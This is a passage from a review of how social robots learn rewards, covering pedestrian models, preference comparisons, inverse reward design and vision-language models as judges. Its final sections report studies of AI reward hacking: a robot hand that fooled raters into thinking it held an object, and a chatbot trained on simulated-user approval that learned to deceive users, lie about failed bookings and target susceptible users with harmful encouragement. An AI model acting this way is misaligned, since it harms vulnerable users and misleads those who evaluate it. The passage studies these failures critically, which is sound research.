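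Wang, Wang and Min (2022) point out in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* that recordings of competent walkers also contain almost no collisions. A robot that learns from them may therefore learn what comfortable walking looks like without learning how bad it is to hit someone.

### Should a robot walk like a person?

Even a perfect model of pedestrians only describes how people behave around other people. People may want a 100-kilogram robot to leave more space than a stranger would, or to be more predictable. Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that copying human walkers is not always desirable, and propose that someone demonstrate the preferred behaviour by steering the robot past pedestrians with a remote control. The same algorithm then learns the weights from these demonstrations.

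In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) collected demonstrations from the people the robot passed. Thirteen participants met a robot in an office hallway and pushed on its force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to go by. These pushes are much better evidence of what people want from a robot than recordings of a hotel entrance, but they are harder to collect because people have to touch the robot, even to show it that it should keep its distance.

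People also walk differently when a robot is near. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) found that walkers tended to give way to a robot even when they were likely to pass first, which they did not tend to do with another person. *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (2018) describes pedestrians who changed direction or slowed down to avoid a robot. A robot that has learned only from encounters between people will therefore predict the wrong paths.

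*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) recorded four users as they crossed paths with a robot. It fitted one reward function for when the robot gave the person priority and another for when it ignored the person. In the example it reports, the learned model predicted people's movements better than a social force model did. Unlike passers-by, the users always knew whether the robot would give them priority or ignore them.

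Better predictions do not make a better reward, however. If people step aside for robots because they are wary of them, a robot that learns this can plan its route assuming they will clear the corridor. Its forecasts will be accurate and its trips fast, but neither shows whether people mind, so someone has to ask them.

### Choosing the better of two clips

One way of asking is a preference comparison between two clips of a robot. Metz and colleagues describe a formalism by Jeon and colleagues that treats demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence. A pedestrian chooses one path out of all the possible ones, and a rater chooses one clip out of two. The usual formula for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, accordingly has the same exponential form:

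$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

R is the total reward the model currently assigns to a clip. If clip A has 3 points and clip B has 4, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 27%. If a rater does choose A, the program adjusts the reward function to raise A's total and lower B's, and the adjustment is larger when the predicted chance of that choice was lower. People find it easier to compare two clips than to judge behaviour on an absolute scale, as they must when they praise a robot during training.

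The prediction depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so adding one point to every step changes neither the prediction nor the fit if the clips are equally long. But the added point rewards a robot for every extra step it takes, which is what led the robots whose trainers gave generous rewards to go round in circles.

Wang, Wang and Min used comparisons to train a navigation policy called FAPL. They object to hand-written rewards because distance is not all that people care about, and because robots find unnatural ways to score, such as repeatedly turning 180 degrees to avoid collisions. Training had four stages:

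1. The researchers steered a simulated robot to its goal 500 times with a keyboard.
2. The robot practised for 3,000 episodes with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that raters would have varied behaviour to judge.
3. Ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons between clips of about 15 seconds. They could also call a pair equal. The program chose pairs whose outcome it was unsure of, and the raters judged the researchers' demonstrations along with everything else.
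4. The robot learned a policy from the resulting reward function, and the program rescored all its stored experience whenever the function changed.

Watching every clip once at normal speed would take 12.5 hours, so each rater had a modest amount of work. The table shows results from simulated tests among 15 pedestrians. JESSI's reward comes from CADRL and SARL, and RGL is a later program of the same kind. APL learned from 1,500 comparisons without the first two stages.

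| Policy | Source of the reward | Time within 0.3 m of someone | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | Hand-written | 43.5% | 41.3 s |
| SARL | Hand-written | 25.1% | 38.7 s |
| RGL | Hand-written | 47.4% | 32.7 s |
| APL | Comparisons | 6.1% | 31.9 s |
| FAPL | Comparisons | 4.8% | 34.1 s |

The gap is large, but the test favours the new policies. The hand-written reward subtracts points only within 0.2 metres, so a robot trained on it is not penalised for travelling 0.25 metres from people, while the test counts all of that time as discomfort. The robots also had only a 90-degree field of view, which particularly hurt RGL, a program designed for a view in all directions. A fairer test would have included a robot trained on a hand-written reward with a discomfort distance of 0.3 metres.

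The researchers then asked people who had walked past the robot to rate it, which most designers of navigation rewards have not done. Ten participants in two groups shared a space of about 23 by 16 metres with a real robot running SARL, APL or FAPL, without knowing which. Those who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot rated FAPL higher for comfort and naturalness. The rest gave all three policies middling marks for comfort. One participant liked FAPL because it turned early to leave enough space, and another found SARL's sudden stops annoying.

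Some of those stops may have come from the hardware, because the researchers set the robot to halt whenever a policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees. The sample is also very small, and the paper reports no statistical test of the ratings. Still, this is direct evidence that some people preferred a robot with a learned reward, which distance measurements cannot provide.

### What comparisons cost and assume

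The people who compared FAPL's clips judged simulated pedestrians as observers, much as the volunteers in Osaka judged recorded scenes of greetings. Their preferences may also differ from those of the people the robot would pass. Someone who works with robots, for example, may tolerate a closer pass than a patient on crutches. More varied raters would help, but using them takes time, and they disagree with each other.

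Several recent projects try to learn more from each human answer or to need fewer answers. *HALO* (2025) asks annotators yes-or-no questions about the view from the robot's camera, such as whether the robot can turn left or is in immediate danger, and lets them carry an answer forward until it changes. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds people's reasons, since a comparison records which clip someone preferred but not why. *SPLC* (2026) has software label the pairs according to set criteria, because people struggle to give enough accurate answers. This requires almost no human labeling, but somebody has to write the criteria, so the reward again depends on the designer's guess about good manners.

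The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about how people choose. Suppose one route is quick but has a 1% chance of a collision. A rater who gives rare accidents more weight than their probability warrants will reject it, and a program that doesn't account for this will overestimate how bad the rater thinks a collision is. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested this in simulated crowds with two kinds of artificial rater, one that weighed risks by their probability and one that distorted them. For both kinds, the program learned a better reward when it assumed the right kind of rater, but with human raters the right assumption isn't known in advance.

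### Comparing a robot's faces

Comparisons can also train behaviour that designers can't measure in a natural unit like metres. Nikola, an android with 35 movable parts in its face and head, had learned expressions by trying to maximise its score from a program that recognises emotions in human faces. People gave low ratings to the happy faces that scored highest. *HAPI* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced that program with a model trained on human comparisons of Nikola's own expressions.

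Six people compared photographs of the android, 100 for each of six emotions. A hundred photographs make 4,950 pairs, but the experimenters used a sorting procedure that skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers, so each person needed fewer than 600 comparisons per emotion. A neural network then learned to score the photographs, using the difference between two scores to predict which photograph people would choose, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The network's predictions were right more than 80% of the time for most emotions.

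Yang and colleagues report that the final rankings agreed perfectly with the individual answers. The sorting procedure guarantees this, because it leaves out any comparison that could reveal a contradiction. A person who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would look just as consistent.

The android then tried 300 expressions for each emotion, which took about 20 minutes. An algorithm used the network's scores to choose what to try next. Thirty-three people recruited online rated photographs of the results, along with expressions based on the old recognition program and others designed by experts.

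| Emotion | Faces learned from comparisons |
|---|---|
| Anger, happiness, surprise | Rated stronger than both alternatives |
| Disgust, sadness | Rated stronger than the experts' faces only |
| Fear | No significant difference |

The average improvements ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 for the three successful emotions, on a scale the paper does not explain. A faulty motor at the corner of the mouth may have limited the sad and fearful faces.

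The result for happiness is the most useful, because it fixes the known failure of the old score. But the six raters were told to pick the stronger expression, so the network learned how intense a face looks, not whether people like it or when it is appropriate. A receptionist robot would therefore score very well by always smiling as intensely as it could.

### A written reward as evidence

Writing a reward by hand is also a choice that reveals something about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If those situations contained no staircases, the lack of a penalty for falling downstairs doesn't mean the designer was indifferent to falls.

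The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols, w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote, w for weights she might have intended, and φ̃ for the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in training. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

The product w · φ̃ is the intended reward that this behaviour earns, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

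$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here P(w) is how plausible the intention was beforehand, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. An intention is therefore likely if the written reward serves it well compared with the alternatives. Two intentions that were equally plausible beforehand and differ only about things absent from training remain equally likely.

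The robot then draws a sample of likely intentions and chooses the path with the best result under the worst of them:

$$\text{path} = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w}\; w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the harder version, the written reward gave 1 point for the target and 0.1 for dirt, and subtracted 0.2 for grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava. The cautious robot mostly went round it, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings, which looked different for lava than for dirt or grass. Both did worse when software first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the software sometimes mistook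 lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a weighted sum that explained behaviour planned on the classified squares and work out how uncertain that sum was.

In a corridor, the forgotten item might be two people talking across the robot's path. Suppose the designer tested the robot only among people walking alone, and driving between the pair would save 1 point of time. The written reward has no penalty for driving between them, but intended values of −5, 0 and +5 would all have produced the same behaviour in training. The worst case is −4 for driving between them and 0 for going round, so the robot goes round, even though nobody wrote a rule about conversations.

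The same caution would keep the robot away from welcome surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and a greeting robot might avoid a visitor who waves in a way it has never seen. In one version of the method, a very unsure robot stays where it is, which in a busy corridor is the freezing robot problem again. The method also depends on features that distinguish unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and the experiment used simple weighted sums as rewards.

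Inverse reward design was tested with simulated designers in Lavaland, an environment with no people. No one seems to have tried it on social behaviour since. The closest work on robot navigation, *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), concerns terrain rather than people. It makes a robot avoid types of terrain, such as water, that rarely or never appeared in its demonstrations.

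Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will eventually have to ask its designer follow-up questions about whatever it is unsure of. This is practical for lava, which the robot would rarely encounter. In a hospital lobby, something unfamiliar happens every few minutes, so the designer would have to be on call all day or let a model answer instead.

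## Vision-language models as judges of social behaviour

A vision-language model (VLM) can answer questions such as whether a delivery robot may drive between two people who are talking, and it can do so within seconds. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, which presumably include etiquette guides, novels and complaints about rude neighbours. If a program converts the model's answers into numbers, the designer can score the robot's social behaviour without choosing a discomfort distance or asking people to compare clips.

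Designers can use a VLM in three ways. It can help score possible motions while the robot is moving. It can also supply some or all of the reward during training. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) cites Rocamonde and colleagues, who call VLMs "zero-shot reward models", meaning they can score a learner without extra training on the task. Finally, a VLM can choose the robot's action without scoring it first. Vision-language-action models, the subject of *Act on What You See* (2026), go furthest in this direction by turning images and instructions directly into movements.

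### Advice on the robot's next move

*VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024) connected a small wheeled robot to GPT-4V, a VLM from OpenAI, and tested how the robot passed people indoors. A fast object detector searched the camera images for people, doors and gestures. When it found one, the program sent GPT-4V the image, the robot's speed and direction, and a few rules, such as keeping to the right when passing someone. GPT-4V had to answer with a direction (left, straight or right) and a speed command (slow down, speed up, constant or stop).

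The program converted this answer into a recommended speed v_h and turning rate ω_h. It then gave each motion the robot could make next, with speed v and turning rate ω, a social cost:

$$C_{\text{social}} = a\,|v - v_h| + b\,|\omega - \omega_h|$$

The weights a and b set how much speed and turning contribute to the cost. The robot's planner added this cost to its usual costs for obstacles and for straying from the goal, then chose the motion with the lowest total.

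GPT-4V therefore recommends one motion without comparing the alternatives, and the formula penalises the others for differing from it. Suppose it recommends turning right at 0.3 radians per second. If b is 1, the penalty is 0.3 points for driving straight on and 0.6 for turning left at the same rate. Yet a left turn might leave the person as much room as a right turn, while driving straight on might leave none, and only the obstacle cost corrects for this.

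The experimenters compared the robot with one that used the same planner without GPT-4V. In each of four situations, seven people walked towards or across the robot's path three times with each method, then rated the robot on statements such as "The robot obstructed my path". The table also counts collisions that the experimenters stepped in to prevent.

| Situation | Collisions in 21 runs, planner alone | Collisions in 21 runs, with GPT-4V | Rating out of 5, planner alone | Rating out of 5, with GPT-4V |
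|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 6 | 3 | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Meeting head-on, person signals "stop" | 4 | 0 | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Crossing paths | 4 | 1 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 8 | 2 | 3.59 | 4.04 |

Song and colleagues also report that the average success rate rose by 27 percentage points, but 25 of those points came from the stop-signal situation. Success there meant reacting to the signal, and the planner alone had only a laser scanner, which cannot recognise one. A camera and a simple rule to stop for a raised hand might have done as well. The collisions and ratings in the other situations are better evidence, and the ratings came from people who had met the robot. However, GPT-4V's instructions contained some etiquette, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model's training from that of the instructions.

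At the doorway, the planner alone often froze, and Song and colleagues think the ratings there were close because this looked like polite waiting.

### A reward for agreeing with an annotator

GPT-4V is too slow for a robot to consult continuously. In *SocialNav-MoE*, Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) trained a much smaller VLM to recommend actions. Here the VLM is the learner, and its reward depends on how closely its answer resembles a sentence that a person wrote. The sentences come from SNEI, a set of 325 images of public places with annotators' descriptions of what a robot should do.

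The model first learned to imitate the annotators' answers and then practised by reinforcement learning. For each training image it produced a group of eight answers, and the program calculated the advantage of each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{standard\ deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Kawabata and colleagues compared three versions of the reward r:

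- Exact match: 1 if the answer is identical to the annotator's sentence, and 0 otherwise.
- Character overlap: the share of the different characters in the annotator's sentence that also appear in the answer.
- Semantic similarity: how closely the words of the two sentences match in meaning.

Whole sentences rarely match exactly. If none of the eight answers does, they all score 0, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing about which answer came closest. Character overlap gives more varied scores, but they can be badly wrong. If the annotator wrote "turn right", the answer "continue straight" gets the full point because it contains every letter in that phrase.

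The semantic similarity reward uses BERT, an older language model that represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Let S_jk be the similarity between token j of the answer, which has n tokens, and token k of the annotator's sentence, which has m. Then

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_k S_{jk}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_j S_{jk}, \qquad r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

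Precision, P, is low if the answer contains things the annotator did not write, and recall, R, is low if it leaves out things the annotator did write. For example, if the annotator wrote "stop and wait for a clear path", the answer "stop" might have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, for a reward of 0.64. According to Kawabata and colleagues, rewarding precision alone encourages short, overly cautious answers, and rewarding recall alone encourages long, repetitive ones.

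The table compares the trained models' answers with the annotators' on 60 test images, using three measures of similarity in meaning. BERTScore compares tokens, SBERT compares whole sentences, and SMS matches content across sentences.

| Reward | BERTScore | SBERT | SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.476 | 0.642 | 0.523 |
| Exact match | 0.477 | 0.645 | 0.532 |
| Character overlap | 0.444 | 0.627 | 0.510 |
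| Semantic similarity | 0.506 | 0.671 | 0.551 |

These results fit the explanation. Exact matching changed the model very little, and character overlap left it worse than no reinforcement learning. Measured by SMS, semantic similarity did 3.6% better than exact matching and 8.0% better than character overlap. But BERTScore is the semantic reward itself, and the other two measures are closely related to it, so the test favours a model trained on that reward, much as tests of distance favour robots trained with distance penalties.

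The same problem affects the comparison with large general models. GPT-4o scored 0.376 on SMS and Anthropic's Claude 0.417, well below the trained model's 0.551. Their recall was fairly close to the trained model's, but their precision was far lower, which suggests that their answers included much of what the annotators said, plus a lot more. Kawabata and colleagues show scenes in which the general models chose to drive on when they should have stopped, but the scores do not separate poor social behaviour from wordiness.

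The reward measures agreement with an annotator's sentence, and nobody asked the people in the images what would have made them comfortable. In one test image, the annotator wanted the robot to continue straight ahead slowly, while the model recommended a slight right turn at slow speed. Kawabata and colleagues consider both acceptable and identify the lack of universal social norms as a problem for training and testing. A training reward of this kind would still have given the right turn a lower score. Kawabata and colleagues have not yet tried the model on a robot.

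### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model may describe good manners correctly when asked and still ignore them while pursuing another goal. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormAct* with 550 simulated scenes covering 11 everyday tasks. In each scene, a VLM planned how to achieve an ordinary goal, such as going to a bin across the road. It could do so politely or rudely, for example by using the crossing or by walking through the traffic. The instructions did not mention the norm, but the image showed what made it relevant.

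Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, planned for every scene. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. The experimenters then repeated the scenes with either a general reminder (a category cue), such as "Please follow traffic rules", or the rule itself (a specific cue), in this case to use the crossing.

| Task | Norm followed, no cue | Category cue | Specific cue |
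|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Washing used dishes | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |

The category cue did not tell the models what to do, so the improvement must have come largely from knowledge they already had but had not used, most clearly in the case of giving way. But the rule alone was not always enough, since even with specific cues the models both followed the norm and reached the goal in only 50.6% of trials. As the hints became more explicit, the models overlooked the norm less often, but more of their failures came from pursuing either the goal or the norm at the expense of the other.

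Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a database of more than 150,000, but this raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Adding a description of the relevant facts, for instance that a tap was running, raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that the main difficulty is noticing which parts of a scene matter. This is plausible, but people wrote the descriptions and chose which facts to mention. One description nearly reveals the rule because it includes an instruction to consider whether the model should enter the bedroom.

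Some of the low scores may also reflect a narrow reading of the instructions. In the dishes task, the model's goal is to eat the bread on the table, and it fails the norm if it doesn't wash the plate afterwards. A robot that does only what it was told may be unhelpful in a home, but it has not necessarily failed to recognise a norm. The scenes are simulated, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms are not culturally universal.

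These results matter most for robots whose VLM chooses the action outright, because their owners will ask them to fetch things without listing the relevant courtesies. A VLM judge has an easier task, closer to that of a planner given a cue, because the designer can ask it directly whether an action is polite. The benchmark also contains a small example of successful judging. For four of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini checked the wording of the planners' messages against set criteria, and the automatic scoring agreed with a human annotator on 238 of 240 sampled outputs.

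### Reading people in a café

Real scenes are harder to judge than short messages. Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) built the *SocialNav-SUB* benchmark to test how well VLMs understand social navigation scenes, because the models' reliability was unclear. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) tested a VLM on recordings of strangers meeting a mobile rubbish bin.

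For five days, a hidden operator drove the bin around a university café and approached people to see whether they had any rubbish. The operator approached some of them at bad moments, such as during a conversation, to record a wide range of reactions. The researchers then replayed 30 of the encounters to a program. The program sent a short video to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when a person glanced at the bin or, if they had not glanced, when the bin came within 1.2 metres of them. The VLM described the person's behaviour and chose whether the robot should approach, leave or wait for a clearer sign.

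One of the experts who had labelled the original recordings checked the VLM's answers. In 108 clips triggered by a glance, its description was right 60% of the time, but its chosen action 73% or 74%, depending on how the program combined several answers. Bu and colleagues explain that the model could miss or invent a detail and still identify what the person wanted.

The program could also be right by luck, since it had only three possible actions. Of the 106 approaches in the full recordings, 64 ended with the robot leaving because nobody was interested, so a robot that always left might have seemed fairly perceptive. Bu and colleagues leave comparisons with simple rules to future work. The VLM's choices never affected anyone, because the operator had already decided what the bin would do.

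To detect unreliable answers, the program ran the VLM on each clip five times. In one version, the robot waited when the five analyses disagreed strongly. This happened in 22 clips, and the expert thought waiting was appropriate in ten of them. Disagreement is therefore at best a rough sign of an unreliable answer, and it cannot reveal a mistake that all five analyses share.

### The wording of the question

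A judge should give the same verdict when irrelevant parts of the question change. *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2026) tested this by changing the general instructions before each question. For each of the 60 SNEI test images, GPT-4o chose one of six actions, such as "Stop" or "Turn Left", and the researchers compared its choice with the annotators' choice.

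| Instructions to GPT-4o | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| A description of its role as a navigation assistant | 50.0% |
| The same, plus competing against other AI systems | 50.0% |
| The same, plus competing against humans | 60.0% |
| The same, plus explaining its reasoning and competing against humans | 63.3% |

Asking for reasons might improve an answer, but competing against humans is irrelevant to how to pass a pedestrian. The gap between the best and worst instructions is only eight images, so some of it could be luck. But on a second set of 160 images, the same instructions came first again, and the plain description of the role came last, ten images behind.

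Small models that the researchers had trained for the task varied much more with the wording of their instructions. One model's agreement with human answers on the second set ranged from 27% to 56%, and was highest when it was instructed to explain its perception and reasoning and to compete against its past self. A designer who relies on such a model has to tune the wording, much as others tune a penalty, and needs a set of human answers to tune it against.

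Xiao and Yamasaki also found that training made the small models' descriptions and reasoning more like the annotators' but did little to improve their choice of action. This is another reason to be cautious about rewarding a model for how closely its sentences resemble those of annotators.

### A formula or a general model?

A VLM's main advantage is that it can respond to circumstances the designer never listed. For example, it can in principle recognise that people are talking and recommend going round them. Designers can also inspect the model's stated reasons and change its behaviour by editing a sentence in the prompt. Song and colleagues suggest that in a country where people walk on the left, the prompt could tell the robot to pass on the left.

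Using a vision-language model (VLM) to judge social behaviour reduces the work of writing a reward but doesn't eliminate it. Someone still has to write the prompt, choose how much the social cost counts relative to reaching the goal, and decide which answers are correct when testing the system. Editing the prompt helps only with cultural differences the designer knows about. The internet represents some languages and cultures far better than others, so a VLM may apply the habits of one place to another without anyone noticing. Bu and colleagues point out that the same gesture can invite contact or signal discomfort depending on the culture, and a model that has learned the wrong convention will consistently misread it.

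Delay is a more practical problem. GPT-4V took two to three seconds to answer. If a robot travels at 0.28 metres per second towards someone walking at 1.3, the gap between them shrinks by three to five metres in that time. In the café, all but one of the people who glanced at the bin did so from within three metres, so a robot that waited for a glance before querying GPT-4V would often get the answer after the person had passed. Smaller models are faster. Kawabata and colleagues report about 0.6 seconds per answer for theirs, compared with 4.7 for GPT-4o. Delay also slows training. A million judgements at three seconds each would take 35 days if requested one at a time, so a designer would probably have the VLM score whole trips or train a faster network to imitate its judgements.

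A VLM's mistakes also do more harm during training than during navigation. The robot that consulted GPT-4V did not learn from its answers, so a bad answer could spoil only one encounter, and the obstacle cost limited the damage. A robot that learns from a VLM will repeat behaviour that the VLM wrongly approves of. Random errors tend to average out over many trials, as they do with noisy brain signals, but a VLM may make the same error whenever it sees the same kind of scene. For example, a VLM that scored still images couldn't see how fast the robot had arrived, so a robot could rush up to a woman with a pushchair, brake hard, and still get the top score for stopping at a polite distance of one metre.

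Scoring video instead would make that trick harder, but four in ten of the VLM's descriptions of the café clips were wrong, so there would still be many other errors to exploit. To find them, a designer would have to compare the model's judgements with the opinions of people who had met the trained robot, and repeat the comparison as the robot's behaviour changed.

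## Machines that influence the people who score them

Asking people what they thought of a robot is a good check on its behaviour only if the robot has not changed what they notice, believe or want. When a reward depends on someone's reaction, a machine can raise it by behaving better or by making that person easier to please. If both bring the same reward, a learning program does not favour better behaviour. By contrast, a robot rewarded for winning at noughts and crosses cannot raise its reward by persuading its opponent that it won, because the board determines the result.

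### A car that plans around other drivers

Autonomous cars usually predict where other drivers will go and keep out of their way. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) explains that this can leave a car unable to merge onto a motorway or stuck at a four-way stop, which is the freezing robot problem in traffic. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead gave a simulated car a model of how a driver would respond to its movements.

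They learned the driver's reward function by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Kretzschmar and colleagues used for pedestrians, from one person's driving in a simulator. Its features described speed, heading, position on the road and closeness to other cars. The model assumes that the driver takes the car's plan u_R as given and chooses her own best response:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H)$$

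The car then chooses the plan that earns it the most reward once her response is included:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

The program plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. The car does not learn these manoeuvres by trial and error.

A simplified example shows why it matters whether the planner models the driver's response. Suppose a driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the speed u of the car in front, so that her reward for driving at speed v is −(v − 30)² − (v − u)². Her best response is v = (30 + u)/2. The car in front is autonomous, and its reward is −(u − 30)². Its designers then add the term −v²/2 to reward it for slowing her down. If the planner treats her speed as fixed, the new term changes nothing and the car stays at 30. If the planner includes her response, the car's best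 speed is 23.3 and she slows to 26.7. Both planners have the same reward function, but only the second can use her response to increase its reward.

Sadigh and colleagues gave a car the usual reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions, then added a term that rewarded it for having a particular effect on a human driver. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience encountered the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

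| Effect rewarded | What the car did | What the drivers did, compared with the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| The driver goes slowly | Merged in front of her | Drove more slowly |
| The driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further to the intended side |
| The driver crosses an intersection first | Reversed slightly | Went first more often |

All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the drivers did not respond exactly as the model predicted. The experimenters specified the effects, and the planner produced the manoeuvres. The study is therefore good evidence that a car can plan how to influence people, but in these tests its designers had rewarded it for doing so. A car may also influence people without such a reward. If it is rewarded only for reaching its destination quickly, it may merge in front of another driver because its plan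 depends on her braking.

The study measured where the drivers went and how fast, but not whether they minded what the car did. The car also affected their behavior for only a few seconds, and presumably didn't change their opinions about driving.

### When influence is ordinary driving

Anyone who changes lanes in heavy traffic influences other drivers. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car that edges into a lane to make the cars there slow down, and defends such influence as a way to make driving safer and more efficient. Zgonnikov and co-authors at Delft describe reversing at an intersection as a signal that the car is giving way, which helps avoid a conflict. The car really is giving way, and the other driver can still choose to wait.

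A car that merges in front of another driver leaves her less choice, and the merge works because she would rather brake than crash. This is ordinary driving if the car needs the lane and gives her enough time to brake. If the car cuts in only to slow her down, as the first reward in the table encourages, most drivers would call it obstruction.

One possible test of manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person knew what the machine was doing and why. A car that reverses to let someone pass meets this test, but one that only pretends to give way would fail it. The test doesn't detect coercion, since a driver who understood why the car had cut in would still have to brake. Detecting coercion also requires asking what would happen to her if she refused.

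A machine can also learn whom it is easiest to influence. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had a car probe drivers, for example by inching forward at an intersection, to estimate their driving style or whether they were paying attention. This worked significantly better than just watching them. The car can use the estimate to protect people. In Sadigh's 2020 example, it does not merge in front of a driver who seems distracted. However, a reward for short journeys would also favour cutting in front of the drivers most likely to give way.

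Some influence serves the person directly. In a handover experiment that Dragan describes, people tended to take an object with whatever grip was most comfortable at that moment, even if they then had to twist an arm to put it down. The robot held the object so that the most comfortable grip was also a good one for putting it down. Its reward was the person's physical comfort over the whole task, and people could still take the object differently.

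### A hand that seemed to hold an object

A machine can also raise its score by changing what a judge sees. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from 2017, in which Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. They fitted the reward function to people's preferences between short clips, which showed the scene from only one angle.

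The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The experimenters fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

The program could learn to fool people without having a concept of deception. Suppose that early in training the hand succeeds in 5% of real attempts to grasp the object but can hide it in 90% of attempts, and that people approve of both results equally. Hiding the object then gets approval 18 times as often. As the program hides the object more, it practices real grasping less, so the gap may last.

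The depth cues helped because the hand either held the object or didn't, and a better view showed which. Some social tasks can be checked in the same way. If a guide robot persuades visitors that it has given them good directions, a designer can find out whether they reached the shop. With a greeting, the designer cares mostly about the visitor's impression, so there may be nothing more reliable to check it against. The designer would have to decide whether the robot had earned that impression fairly.

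### Language models trained on simulated users

A robot that talks can influence people in many more ways than a robot hand can, and social robots increasingly use language models for conversation, as the mall guide did. The evidence about what happens when such models are trained on people's approval comes from chatbots rather than robots.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and judged its replies. In each round, the training program collected conversations, selected those with especially good or bad feedback, and adjusted the model to make the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely. The experiment used 128,000 different openings across four kinds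 of conversation.

| Conversation | Why a bad reply could earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | The user cannot see that the booking has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user enjoys the result at first and gives better feedback afterwards | To leave out the risks |
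| Politics | The user likes agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Results were similar for Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

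In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by dividing users into two groups. The susceptible users had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the independent users did not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. The same happened when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible.

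The reward favours targeting susceptible users even if the gain is tiny. Suppose susceptible users approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of honest ones, while other users approve of 10% of encouraging replies and 80% of honest ones. The learner then earns the most approval by giving encouraging replies to susceptible users and honest replies to everyone else.

| Policy | Average approval when 2% are susceptible |
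|---|---|
| Always encourage | 11.6% |
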